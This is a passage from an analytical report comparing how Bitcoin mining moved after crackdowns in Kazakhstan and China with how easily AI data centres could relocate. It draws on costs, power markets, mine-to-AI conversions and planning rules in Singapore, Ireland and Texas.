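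Enforcement against grey miners came later still. Between 18 and 20 February 2022, officials stopped 34 illegal sites with a combined load of 202 megawatts (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining*). Over the next two months, more than 100 unregistered operations closed. Astana Hub expelled its mining companies, and the authorities told some of them, including Xive, to pay tax on equipment they had imported duty-free.

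These measures did drive some companies out. BigBlock Datacenter, a French-led group that had mined in Kazakhstan since 2017, stayed for a few months after the power cuts. Its co-founder had the machines driven to Siberia after a friend in the government warned him that the crackdown would go further. Customs officers seized the machines of other miners who tried the same route.

### BitFuFu's partial exit

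BitFuFu, which rents out mining capacity over the internet, started in 2020 with money from Bitmain, a maker of mining machines. In 2021 it shipped 80,000 machines from China to Kazakhstan. If each drew as much power as Bitmain's S19 Pro, together they would have used 260 megawatts, about the output of a small power plant.

In December 2021, after weeks of power rationing, BitFuFu was abandoning its mining machines in Kazakhstan and buying new ones from Bitmain for use in the United States, according to CoinDesk's *Bitmain-Backed BitFuFu Abandons Mining Rigs In Kazakhstan Due to Power Rationing* (2021). A month later, the company told Forkast that it was relocating servers to North America and would "assess the remaining computing power in Kazakhstan" once the power supply recovered. Both accounts could be true if BitFuFu replaced some machines and moved others. This made little difference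 to customers, because they rented hash rate and did not need to know which machine supplied it.

In the same month, BitFuFu announced a plan to list on Nasdaq, and it completed the listing in 2024. *Bitmain-Backed BitFuFu Lists on Nasdaq via SPAC Merger* (TheEnergyMag, 2024) reports that the company's prospectus listed access to 374 megawatts at 17 sites in the United States, Portugal, Laos and Kazakhstan. So the best-known company to leave Kazakhstan either kept some capacity there or went back. It could be flexible because it owned so little. In the first half of 2023, it rented 80% of its machines from Bitmain and ran its own mining at Bitmain's sites.

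BIT Mining made a similar choice. Data Center Dynamics' *Bit Mining abandons plans to build cryptomine data center in Kazakhstan* reported that the company left its machines running in other companies' buildings in the country when it cancelled its own data centre, a joint project of up to 100 megawatts in which it had planned to invest $9.33 million. Both companies were willing to leave machines in Kazakhstan for as long as the machines earned something, but not to invest more in a country with unreliable power.

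Local owners of buildings had no such choice. By October 2022 Enegix was running its mine at a fraction of its capacity, from midnight to 8 a.m. and at weekends, on power imported from Russia. Workers at another mine in Ekibastuz, which once had 10,500 machines, were packing them up to send back to their foreign owners, and some of the machines had rusted in place.

### Licences and quotas

A law that took effect in April 2023 required miners to hold a licence. Licences last three years, with one type for companies that have their own data centre and another for companies that keep machines in someone else's. The government keeps a register of machines, and miners must use a state-accredited pool with its servers in Kazakhstan. The original law also required miners to sell at least 50% of their coins through licensed exchanges in Astana in 2024 and 75% from 2025 (KPMG, 2023). The amended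 text sets the requirement at 50% (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2023).

The limits on buying electricity matter more. Daniyar Mubarakov, the head of the country's mining association, said in Interfax-Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan is shifting from restricting cryptocurrency mining to its developing* (2025) that miners may get power from four sources. They can bid at auction for the country's surplus power, which is usually available only at night, import power, generate their own off the grid or buy from certain renewable plants. The surcharge has risen to 2 tenge per kilowatt-hour for grid power and stands at 1 tenge for off-grid power. Miners may not run any other business in their data centres, such as hosting AI servers.

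Mubarakov said that Kazakhstan had 195 registered miners in 2022 and 55 in 2024. The law probably accounts for part of that fall, but most foreign miners had left before it existed, and registration in 2022 had different requirements from a licence in 2024. The number has since partly recovered. Valiyeva (2026), in *Kazakhstan Collected 35 Billion Tenge From Legal Crypto Miners*, counted 78 companies, 35 of them with their own data centres.

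Their output has gone the other way:

| | Bitcoin mined by licensed companies | Approximate share of all new coins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 3,400 | 1.6% |
| 2025 | 2,300 | 1.4% |
| January–May 2026 | 519.5 | 0.8% |

The shares account for the scheduled halving of Bitcoin's mining reward in April 2024, which cut issuance to about 450 coins a day. Even with that adjustment, legal mining in Kazakhstan lost half its share in two years, and its share is now tiny compared with the 18% that Cambridge recorded for the whole country in August 2021.

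Nobody knows how much illegal mining there is on top of this. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan explores new energy sources for cryptocurrency mining* reports that the prime minister said in 2026 that international studies had ranked the country among the world's top ten for mining in late 2025. Authorities keep uncovering illegal cases. Narikbaeva's *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms* reports that power companies in the east of the country spent two years secretly selling miners electricity meant for households and public buildings, making an illegal profit of 9 billion tenge. Investigators also confiscated nearly 1,300 machines from a mining farm in the capital, according to Tengrinews' *Mining farm was uncovered in Astana*. The quotas may encourage illegal mining, because miners would pay for much more daytime power than suppliers can legally sell them.

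The government now wants miners back, as long as they help pay for the power system. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Implements the «70/30» Model for Energy Infrastructure Modernization* describes a model in which data centres and miners attract private investment in new generating units by acting as long-term customers. Mubarakov said 70% of the additional electricity would go to data centres and 30% to the public grid. A 2026 decree also lets miners generate power from surplus oil-field gas, according to Euronews' *Kazakhstan wants crypto miners to use power generated by excess oil field gas* (2026).

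A third scheme began in the summer of 2026. "Strategic" miners can sign long-term contracts with power producers at regulated prices in return for giving the state 10% of their coins after electricity costs. According to *Kazakhstan Turns to Strategic Mining to Boost Crypto Reserves* (2026), an applicant must own a data centre of at least 150 megawatts at a single address, and each machine must run at 150 terahashes per second or more, which excludes the S19 Pro. The government has set aside 300 megawatts from a power station in Ekibastuz, enough for two sites of the minimum size. Enegix's mine in the same town has a capacity of exactly 150 megawatts.

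### How Texas pays miners to stop

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid and wholesale power market for most of the state. Wholesale prices follow supply and demand, so they can jump during a heat wave. Miners can profit from this in two ways.

One is to resell electricity. A miner can sign a long-term contract to buy a certain amount of power for years ahead at an agreed price. If the contract allows resale, the miner can choose every hour between using the power and selling it back at the current ("spot") price. It should keep mining only if

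value of the coins mined with 1 MWh > spot price of 1 MWh

This comparison leaves out the contract price because the miner has committed to paying it whether or not it mines. A cheaper contract therefore raises the miner's profit but does not change when it should switch off.

The other source of income is demand response, in which the grid operator pays large users for being ready to cut their consumption when it asks. Mining suits this well because a mine can stop quickly and restart later, losing only the income from the hours in between.

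Riot Platforms, which runs a very large mine at Rockdale in central Texas, reported a record month in August 2023, during a long heat wave. Its *Riot Produces 333 Bitcoin While Realizing Expanded Benefits of Power Strategy* (2023) lists $24.2 million in credits for power sold back and about $7.5 million for demand response, a total of $31.7 million. Riot sold 300 bitcoin for $8.6 million that month, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texan Bitcoin miners profit by using less electricity* (2024).

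Riot earned $31.7 million by not mining. News reports said that Texas had paid the full amount, but as Riot pointed out, ERCOT paid only about $7 million (No BS Bitcoin, *ERCOT Paid Riot Platforms $7 Million to Shut Down During Heat Wave*, 2023). The rest was the market value of electricity that Riot had already bought.

Riot's credits were worth at least six times as much as the coins it gave up by switching off, on either of two estimates. Riot said that it had released more than 84,000 megawatt-hours and cut its use by over 95% at times of peak demand. Its machines had a total capacity of 10.7 EH/s. If they were about as efficient as the S19 Pro, they would have used around 235,000 megawatt-hours in a full month, so Riot was switched off for roughly 36% of the time. It would then have lost about 185 coins, worth $5.3 million at the price it got for the coins it sold. Blockworks' *Riot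 racks up over $31M in energy credits due to Texas heat* (2023) notes that Riot mined 19% fewer coins in August than in July, a smaller loss of about 78 coins or $2.2 million, but Riot had also switched off for part of July.

August was exceptional. Riot received only about $7.8 million in credits in July, and in September it earned $11 million from selling power back and $9 million from selling coins. The income from power depends on the weather, so a miner cannot count on it every month. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, has also changed the terms for large new power users.

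Some consumer advocates think it unfair that miners can profit in this way while households cannot. An executive at Bitdeer, another mining company in Texas, replied that miners were only following the same rules as other industries. If so, miners benefited from general market rules rather than a special exemption. The Texas market rewards anyone who can stop using power at short notice, which miners could do more easily than a steelworks or a hospital.

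### Counting the machines

The United States found it difficult to measure how much mining it had by asking the miners. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the statistical arm of the Department of Energy, ordered 82 mining companies to answer an emergency survey about their electricity use. Riot and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry association, sued on 22 February. They accused the government of "invasive government data collection" (Baker McKenzie, *To end a lawsuit Department of Energy agrees to halt its survey*, 2024) and said the survey was politically motivated (Rowe, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*, 2024).

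A judge quickly approved a delay, and on 1 March, eight days after the lawsuit began, the government settled. It agreed to end the survey and destroy the answers it had received, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Final Agreement On EIA Emergency Survey Released* (2024). It could publish a new proposal, but the public would have 60 days to comment. The dispute was largely about whether the government could skip the normal procedure by declaring an emergency, and the settlement did not establish that it has no right to the information. Still, a handful of well-funded miners had stopped a national survey in just over a week, and that survey covered only electricity, which is much less sensitive than what a machine is computing or for whom.

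Texas's own registration law, Senate Bill 1929 of 2023, requires mining facilities in the ERCOT region to register with the state's Public Utility Commission if they need more than 75 megawatts and can interrupt much of that demand. A mine could run about 23,000 S19 Pros, not counting cooling, before reaching that threshold, and a company with several smaller sites might not have to register any of them. The law helps grid planners, who mainly need to know about the biggest users, but it does not produce a full count of the state's machines.

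Kazakhstan went much further, with its register of machines and accredited pools, and it can now report legal output to half a coin. The government still does not know how much illegal mining there is. In 2021 it thought illegal farms might be using up to twice as much electricity as registered ones, so even a perfect register of the legal industry would have missed up to two thirds of the electricity used for mining.

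### Did lenient rules draw miners to Texas?

The timing counts against this explanation, at least for the first wave. At the end of 2021, after most of the machines leaving China had been installed elsewhere or put in storage, Cambridge estimated that Georgia had 30.76% of American hash rate, Texas 11.22%, Kentucky 10.93%, and New York, where politicians were already discussing restrictions, 9.77%. The state figures come from the same mining pools as the national map and share its weaknesses, but the error would have to be very large for Texas to have been ahead of Georgia. Texas must have gained its reputation as the capital of mining mostly after 2021.

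Cambridge suggested that cheap electricity, available hosting space and favourable legislation had drawn miners to the leading states. For Georgia, it cited a bill dated February 2022. The state already had almost a third of American mining by then, so the bill cannot have drawn those miners, though it may have helped to keep them there.

Kazakhstan is even harder for the theory to explain. In mid-2021 it had no licensing system for miners, offered them tax breaks and failed to control the illegal ones, yet miners began to leave within months. American rules were stricter in at least one way that mattered to them. In 2021 a machine shipped from China to Texas faced a 25% American tariff, which cost its owner far more than Kazakhstan's electricity surcharge would have. The tariff came on top of the 3.9% tax on imported machines that Mubarakov gives for Texas, compared with 12% in Kazakhstan.

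The reliability of the power supply seems to have mattered more to miners than its price. Miners in Kazakhstan paid much less for power than they expected to pay in the United States, until they could not buy it at all. Komaromi and colleagues found that heat deters miners, which makes Texas an odd choice unless something else compensates. Income from reselling power could do so, since power prices tend to peak in the hot weather that makes mining expensive.

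The first machines probably went largely where sites were available. In early 2022 the United States was short of the electrical equipment that mining farms need, so miners took whatever sites they could find. BIT Mining went to Ohio, where it was planning a site of up to 150 megawatts, according to CoinDesk (2022). Xive's co-founder travelled to the United States to look for partners and came home without a site.

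American capital markets were useful to large miners, but companies could raise money there without mining in the United States. Bit Digital and BIT Mining were both listed in New York while their machines were in China. Miners could also list there whether they operated in Texas or Georgia, so a listing does not explain why so many chose Texas.

The evidence is better for the remaining explanation, legal predictability, though it consists of a few cases. CoinDesk reported that in November 2021 Kazakhstan's energy ministry and KEGOC signed an agreement with the mining industry that was meant to prevent rationing. Within three months KEGOC had cut the miners off completely, and soon afterwards the government was demanding tax on imports it had exempted. BigBlock learned from a friend what was coming. In the United States, Riot went to court over a questionnaire and got what it wanted in eight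 days. A former vice president of the mining pool Poolin told Forkast that clear rules and a stable government, along with cheap electricity, drew miners to the country.

Predictability explains why a miner might prefer the United States to Kazakhstan, but Georgia and Ohio offered it too. The best explanation for Texas in particular is its power market, where a miner whose contract lets it resell power can profit from the kind of shortage that ruined mines in Kazakhstan. No study has separated the market's effect from those of land, wind and solar power, and local politics. Riot's record month came two years after the Chinese ban, so it is not evidence of what miners expected when they arrived. The right to resell power depends on market rules that ERCOT and the state must keep enforcing, so it is hard to call it an absence of regulation.

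## Is an AI data centre as easy to move as a mining farm?

An AI data centre is not as easy to move as a mining farm, at least once its chips are running. It costs many times more per megawatt than a mining farm, spends a much smaller share of its budget on electricity, and often has a tenant with a lease of 12 to 20 years, so cheaper power elsewhere is a weak reason to move it. A company that has not yet built its data centre is much freer to choose a location.

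### What a megawatt costs

The largest AI sites cost about $44 million per megawatt of server power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* by the research group Epoch AI. The group attributes $30 million to IT hardware and $14 million to everything else, such as buildings, electrical equipment and land. A megawatt of S19 Pro mining machines would have cost $2 million at the $6,500 that Bit Digital paid for a new machine in 2021.

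Mining buildings are cheap too. BIT Mining planned to put $9.33 million into its abandoned project in Kazakhstan, a site of up to 100 megawatts. Even if its partners had contributed ten times as much, the site would have cost only about $1 million per megawatt. TeraWulf (2026) expects to spend $8 million to $10 million per megawatt converting a mining site in New York State to AI. Core Scientific, another American miner that is now a landlord, estimates $11 million to $12 million per megawatt for its newest sites, according to MarketBeat's *What Core Scientific (CORZ) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. Neither figure includes the chips, which the tenants supply.

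Electricity dominates a miner's costs. In 2025 Core Scientific spent $218.9 million on mining its own coins, of which $122.4 million, or 56%, went on power. Without depreciation, the share was 80%. For AI, Epoch AI modelled a typical American data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment and arrived at a total cost of $8.5 billion a year. The model has an average load of 71%, a further 14% of electricity for cooling and other overheads, and a power price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity bill is then

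1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $591 million a year

or about 7% of the total. The investment firm Bernstein's estimate is higher, at $1.3 billion, as *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports, because it uses a price of 15 cents and a site running at full load. Even that would be only about 14% of the yearly cost.

| | Bitcoin mine | AI data centre |
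| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware, per megawatt | About $2 million (2021) | About $30 million |
| Electricity's share of yearly cost | 56% | About 7% |
| Working life of the hardware | 2 to 5 years | 3 to 7 years, depending on the assumption |
| Contract with a customer | Not needed | Often 12 to 20 years |
| Income lost by leaving 1 MWh unused | About $63 | About $1,200 |

The last row compares how well each business tolerates interruption. Riot's shutdowns in August 2023 cost it about $63 in coins for each megawatt-hour it released. In Epoch AI's model, an AI operator must earn about $1,200 per megawatt-hour to break even. If an operator earning that much followed the Texan miners' rule, it would switch off only when electricity sold for more than $1,200 per megawatt-hour. A developer can pause a training run and restart it from a saved copy, so the main obstacle is the cost of idle chips.

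Both industries buy from a handful of chip makers. For AI, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Five American companies have over 70% of the world's AI computing power, while Chinese companies have just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. A regulator would find these owners much more easily than Kazakhstan found its grey miners.

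### Would a server move for cheaper power?

Suppose a server with eight AI chips draws 10 kilowatts all year. If moving it cuts the price of power by $0.03 per kilowatt-hour, the same gap used earlier for the mining machine, its owner saves 10 × 8,760 × $0.03 = $2,628 a year. At $30 million per megawatt, the hardware costs about $300,000.

Epoch AI's estimate of yearly costs works out at $85,000 for a 10-kilowatt server, or $233 a day. The server has to earn at least this much to cover its costs. Switching it off saves about $16 a day in electricity, so each idle day costs the owner $217 or more.

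| | S19 Pro mining machine, 2021 | Eight-chip AI server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $6,500 | About $300,000 |
| Yearly saving on power | $854 | $2,628 |
| Saving as a share of the price | 13% | 0.9% |
| Loss per idle day | $26.70 | At least $217 |
| Idle days that cancel a year's saving | 32 | 12 |

A 30-day move would cost the owner of an AI server about $6,500 in lost income, equal to two and a half years of savings from the move, before any spending on transport or a new site. Many of Bit Digital's machines waited at least three and a half months for power in North America. If an AI server waited that long, the lost income would equal almost nine years of savings, which is longer than the server is likely to last.

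The result depends on how long the IT equipment lasts. In Epoch AI's model, the site costs $7 billion a year if the equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. With a three-year life, eight idle days are enough to cancel the saving.

Rent is another obstacle to moving. At the end of September, Core Scientific was charging tenants over $700 million a year for 485 megawatts, or at least $14,400 a year for every 10 kilowatts (Core Scientific, 2026). A tenant that removed its server but still owed the rent would pay more than five times as much in rent as it saved on power.

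Under a ban, the gain from moving a server is its whole income, as it was for mining machines. For the server, that is at least $79,000 a year after electricity. The owner would therefore try hard to move or sell it, if they could find a site and export rules allowed the shipment.

### What ties chips to a building

A mining machine works alone, so removing it does not affect its neighbours. The chips in a training cluster constantly exchange results, so a company that moved a few hundred servers would weaken the rest of the cluster and need a new network for the ones it moved.

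Network problems can delay a site even after the building and chips are in place. IREN, a former mining company that now runs an AI cloud, postponed its target of more than $4 billion in yearly recurring revenue from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027 because a customer wanted a network upgrade at its Texas data centre. IBTimes AU's *IREN Stock Rebounds 23% From 52-Week Low* (2026) linked the upgrade to Microsoft's requirements. A Bitcoin mine sends so little data that it would never need such an upgrade.

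The cost of cooling is only a modest obstacle to moving an AI data centre. Bernstein puts it at about 4% of capital cost, and in Epoch AI's model liquid cooling adds 7% to 10% to construction costs. But a building designed for air cooling may not suit the densest racks of chips, so fewer buildings can house the newest hardware.

New sites also take time to build. According to Quartz (2026), the fastest gigawatt project is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Elon Musk's xAI aimed to bring to that size in 12 months. TeraWulf expects to deliver its first buildings in Kentucky to the AI developer Anthropic in late 2027 and the rest by mid-2028. A company moving an AI cluster would need to have the new site ready before it switched anything off.

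These constraints don't apply to a company that has not chosen its site yet. It has no building to abandon and no running chips to interrupt, so it can compare countries much as a miner would. But it will probably give more weight to speed than to cheap electricity. For the gigawatt site in Epoch AI's model, power that is three cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper saves $213 million a year, or 2.5% of the total cost. If the chips have arrived and the site has no power, each month of delay costs about $660 million, or about three years of that saving. A government that can connect a data centre quickly may therefore attract more AI investment than one that offers cheap power several years later.

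### Training far away, serving close by

Companies can train AI models almost anywhere with enough power and a good connection, because no user is waiting for an answer. But few places can supply the hundreds of megawatts that a large training cluster needs.

Running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a company can spread copies over many smaller sites, but some services need to be near their users. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal takes at least a tenth of a second to reach a server 10,000 kilometres away and return. People would notice this delay in a spoken conversation, but hardly in a written answer that takes several seconds to produce. For an AI agent that works on a task for hours, it makes no practical difference. As more of the demand comes from such agents, location may come to matter almost as little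 for serving as it does for training.

Laws on data location can restrict where a data centre operates more than network delay does. A bank or hospital may have to keep customers' records in the country, and any request it sends to a model could contain some of them. Training data can contain personal information too, but the developer can deal with that once, when assembling the data.

The same chips can often both train models and serve users. A country that attracts data centres to serve local users may therefore also gain training capacity, which a government would miss if it counted only sites built for training.

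### Turning mines into AI data centres

Several large American miners are now turning into AI landlords or cloud companies. Their accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show how far they have gone:

| | AI revenue in the quarter | Mining revenue in the quarter | AI contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core Scientific | $215.4 million | $17.5 million | More than $24 billion |
| IREN | $200 million | $28 million | $20.3 billion |
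| TeraWulf | $63.0 million | $13.2 million | $19 billion from Anthropic alone |

TeraWulf shifted quickly from mining to AI. A year earlier, it had earned $43.4 million from mining and only $7.2 million from AI, according to The Block's *TeraWulf's bitcoin mining revenue falls 69% as HPC leasing surges* (2026). Cipher Digital, another miner, recorded its first revenue from leasing to AI customers in the third quarter of 2026. NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reported that it also extended the lease at its Barber Lake site to 20 years, under a contract worth $9.1 billion.

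Core Scientific has gone furthest, and expects to stop mining altogether by the end of 2026. Its main tenant, CoreWeave, is a cloud company that rents out AI chips and has 12-year leases on about 590 megawatts. The capacity CoreWeave pays for rose from 120 to 485 megawatts in the first nine months of 2026. In July Core Scientific (2026) announced 15-year agreements with the chip maker AMD for another 530 megawatts, worth more than $14 billion.

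Core Scientific kept very little of its mines apart from their power. It said its conversions were "designed to retain access to electrical power under our control". Much of the rest had to be removed, and the company had to correct its accounts for 2024 and 2025 because it had kept counting the value of mining facilities it had already committed to demolishing. The old machines were also worth little. In the first half of 2026, all its sales of property and equipment brought in $3.9 million, less than 2% of what it earned from AI tenants in the same months. Anyone who bought a machine could keep mining elsewhere, so a conversion can displace mining much as a ban does.

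IREN reused more. In early 2026 its managers told investors that "ASICs are coming out of those data centers, and GPUs are going in" at Mackenzie and Canal Flats, two of its sites in British Columbia, according to a transcript on Equibles. It had finished refitting the data centre at Prince George, its third Canadian site, for air-cooled Nvidia B200 and B300 chips. But it was building four new data centres at Childress in Texas for Microsoft's chips.

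TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site in New York ran 245 megawatts of mining and 22.5 megawatts of AI hosting in late 2025, according to Blockspace's *TeraWulf Q3 earnings*. By the end of September 2026, it had 102 megawatts of AI capacity in operation and 336 more under construction. The company is repurposing parts of the mining infrastructure, but the planned AI capacity is much larger than the old mine's, so the power the miners used can supply only part of it.

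These deals also separate the three things a regulator might want to control. Core Scientific owns the building, CoreWeave owns the chips, and CoreWeave's customers, including OpenAI, use the computing power. IREN buys chips itself and sells access to them, which is a much more expensive business. Its capital spending was $5 billion in a single quarter.

### Is the machine or the powered site scarce?

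The conversions suggest that American companies value the site more than the buildings and machines on it. Core Scientific demolished buildings and sold machines to make better use of its grid connections. CoreWeave paid for most of the construction in the fourth quarter of 2025, funding $226.2 million of the $279.2 million that Core Scientific spent.

Core Scientific even kept mining at a loss. In the second quarter of 2026, its own mining brought in $21.5 million and cost $23.8 million before depreciation. According to a summary of its March earnings call, the company had described mining as in "runoff mode", continuing to meet minimum levels of power use. This let the company keep its grid capacity until tenants could take it over.

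A company that starts with a new site faces a long wait for power. Core Scientific is considering new sites that would get power only in 2029 or later, while its next AMD building, on a site it already had, should open in the first half of 2027. Hut 8 (2026), which also has roots in mining, calls its strategy "power-first" and has agreed to buy two Texas sites that already have electricity.

A rough calculation shows why a miner would convert to AI hosting. At the Cambridge survey's median price of $45 per megawatt-hour, Core Scientific's 2025 power bill would have bought an average of 310 megawatts. On that estimate, its mining revenue after power costs was about $340,000 per megawatt for the year. AI tenants now pay over $1.4 million per megawatt a year, with electricity charged separately. The AMD contract comes to about $1.8 million per megawatt a year, enough to repay the building cost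 in six or seven years, not counting interest and running costs.

There is also a good argument that the chips matter more than the site. They account for about two thirds of the capital cost, and a powered building earns nothing from AI without them. In early 2026, IREN had finished its data centre at Prince George but was still waiting for the last of the chips. Sites may also be getting easier to buy. Core Scientific's chief executive said in November that more were coming up for sale as some developers ran short of money.

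How easily an AI data centre can move depends on the buyer. A large American company can order the best chips but has trouble finding somewhere to power them, so control over grid connections matters most. A Chinese company may have plenty of power at home but no permission to import those chips, so control over chip sales matters more for it. Mining offers little guidance on chip controls, because no government restricted mining machines the way the United States restricts AI chips.

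### Which lessons from mining apply to AI?

Miners left Kazakhstan over power cuts, and AI operators have even more reason to avoid them because they have more to lose. At $217 a day for every 10 kilowatts, a blackout at a 100-megawatt AI data centre costs about $2.2 million a day. Small differences in tax or power prices, however, should matter less to AI operators than they did to miners.

The AI industry's growth is a good argument for expecting it to relocate as easily as Bitcoin mining. Just as miners elsewhere plugged in other machines after the Chinese ban, AI companies could respond to a strict law by sending their next order of chips to another country. If a company doubles its capacity in a year, half of its capacity at the end of that year will be in places it chose during the year, even if no server moves. Customers can also switch to rented chips abroad without waiting for anyone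 to build.

However, AI has no mechanism that replaces lost capacity as automatically as Bitcoin's reward system does. When an AI data centre closes, its customers have to find another supplier with free chips, and that supplier needs a powered site, a fast network and often a loan secured on a long lease. Higher chip rental prices would encourage companies to build more, but probably over years rather than months.

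Large training clusters, which matter most for compute governance, are also harder to hide than mining farms. Miners in China survived the ban partly by splitting up into small sites. A few AI servers could escape notice in the same way, since an eight-chip server draws only as much power as three S19 Pro mining machines. But a company could not spread a large training cluster across hundreds of small sites without losing the fast links between servers that it depends on.

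Miners that have moved into AI are much less mobile than they were. In 2021 a mining company could ship its machines abroad within weeks if it had somewhere to put them. Core Scientific now has tenants for the next 12 to 15 years and $4.3 billion of long-term debt. If it moved, it would have to leave behind the buildings whose income is supposed to repay that debt.

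## Do energy and planning rules change where data centres are built?

Energy and planning rules change where companies build data centres, most clearly when a government refuses new sites or keeps developers waiting for years. Rules that only raise the cost of a site have a weaker effect. Almost all the evidence concerns new buildings, as one would expect given how expensive it is to move AI chips that are already in use.

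The main rules differ in how they work and in the size of data centre they cover:

| Rule | Data centres covered | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore, 2019–2022 | All new ones | Stops construction |
| Ireland, 2021–2025 | All that want a grid connection | Allows a connection only if it suits the needs of the electricity system |
| Ireland, from December 2025 | Main conditions apply above 10 MVA, roughly 10 MW | Requires new generating capacity |
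| Texas Senate Bill 6, 2025 | 75 MW or more at one site | Makes developers share grid costs and disclose more |
| US local measures, November 2026 | Varies, often above 25 MW | Caps, pauses, bans or public votes |

### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

In 2019 Singapore began reviewing its data centres because of their energy use and emissions, and stopped the construction of new ones, according to Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022). Existing data centres, which had a capacity of about 1,000 MW in 2021, kept running. Singapore lifted the pause on new construction in 2022.

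Singapore's earlier growth gives a rough idea of what the pause prevented. iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* reports that the country added 768 MW between 2015 and 2020, or roughly 150 MW a year. At that rate it would have added about 450 MW in three years. EdgeProp's *New data centre demand has not stopped benefit Johor* puts the limit on new applications after the pause at 60 MW a year, 90 MW below the earlier rate. By 2026 the total shortfall would be about 800 MW, minus anything built under the 2024 plan described in Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity* (2024).

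Johor, the Malaysian state across a causeway from Singapore, grew by much more than that. Its contracted capacity rose from under 400 MW at the end of 2023 to over 2.3 GW, according to Structure Research figures in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 Caijing article about Chinese companies that rent computing power in South-East Asia. If Singapore would have stayed on its old trend without its restrictions, they account for about a third of Johor's capacity.

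That share could be too low. The AI boom would have sped up building in Singapore as well, and developers choose sites long before customers sign contracts. DC Byte (2024) counted over 1,500 MW in Johor in February 2024, including early-stage projects, and found that most of the growth had come in the previous three years, a period that began during the pause. But Singapore may have been running out of room anyway. The Star's *Moody's Ratings* (2024) reported that the ratings agency Moody's attributed the pause to limited land.

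Moody's said the pause had directly increased demand for data centres in Malaysia. Its examples included GDS, a Chinese operator that had invested about $3 billion in two data centres in Johor. In the South China Morning Post's *Singapore spillover of data centres benefits Malaysia's Johor* (2024), local businesses also described data centres switching from Singapore to Johor. These accounts don't prove that any particular company would otherwise have built in Singapore, but switching was unusually easy because Johor is close enough for a data centre there to serve users in Singapore almost as well as one in Singapore itself.

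Johor's growth has put pressure on local resources. King & Wood Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC* reports that Malaysia's federal and state governments are trying to deal with this pressure. If they also restrict building, some of the demand could move to a third country. DC Byte found that Batam, a nearby Indonesian island, had already gained from Singapore's pause.

### Ireland's four-year wait

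Ireland restricted data centres by limiting their connections to the electricity grid, which was under most strain around Dublin. In November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told the grid companies to offer a data centre a connection only if this suited the electricity system's needs. The CRU considered a moratorium inappropriate, but William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* argues that the criteria were strict enough to amount to one.

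The CRU published its final replacement policy on 12 December 2025. It covers all new applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) describes two main conditions for data centres that can draw more than 10 MVA from the grid. They must provide new generators, on site or nearby, that can run on demand, and new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of their yearly electricity use. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reported that the generators must also supply homes and businesses, and that the grid companies must consider whether the site is in an area short of electricity.

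Meeting these conditions is expensive, but probably affordable for an AI company. If generators cost $2 million per megawatt, buying enough to power the whole site would add less than 5% to the cost of the largest AI data centres, which Epoch AI estimates at $44 million per megawatt. The renewable condition is more demanding. A site that draws 100 MW on average would need new plants that produce 80 MW on average, or about 270 MW of wind turbines if they run at 30% of their capacity. But selling the turbines' electricity would cover much of their cost. Under the 2021 direction, no amount of spending guaranteed a developer a connection.

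The blocked projects are hard to trace. Ireland has no equivalent of Johor, a single neighbouring place whose growth would show the effect. Developers could have chosen another part of Ireland, built in another country or waited. A developer refused in late 2021 would have waited four years for the new policy, longer than some estimates of an AI chip's working life, so a company with chips on order would have had to install them elsewhere.

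### Texas charges for connections

Texas is setting conditions on large data centres rather than trying to stop them. Senate Bill 6 requires the state's Public Utility Commission to set connection standards for customers that need more than 75 MW at a single site and to make those customers share the cost of connection, Mayer Brown (2025) explains. The commission's draft rule of March 2026 would also require developers to disclose more about their projects and take on substantial financial obligations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026). One aim is to avoid putting up power lines for data centres that are never built.

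The law also affects developers who want to supply their own power. Tsveklova and Jamison (2025) warn in *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Co-Location Rules for Data Centers* that projects beside existing power plants may face changes to their timetable, cost and design. Mondaq's *SB 6 implementation shaping data center future in Texas* reports that the new standards will require backup generation.

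The law does not seem to have deterred developers so far. Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects In Texas* (2025) reported that requests to connect large users to the Texas grid rose from 56 GW to 205 GW in the year to October 2025, and 70% of that was for data centres. By March 2026 the queue had reached 410 GW, about 87% of it for AI data centres, according to the Compute Law Blog.

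Most of the data centres in the Texas queue will never be built. The queue had about 357 GW of AI data centres, while *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) counts only 430 GW of existing and announced data centres across the whole United States by the end of 2030, and treats that total as an upper bound. Many of the Texas requests were speculative, so if the queue shrinks once developers have to put down money, that will not be good evidence that data centres have left the state.

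The Compute Law Blog gives the proposed financial security as $50,000 per megawatt. This should discourage people with no money and no customers. On a 1 GW site it comes to $50 million, about 0.1% of the cost of an AI data centre that size, so it is unlikely to send a serious developer to another state unless the grid connection is also slow.

### American towns vote on data centres

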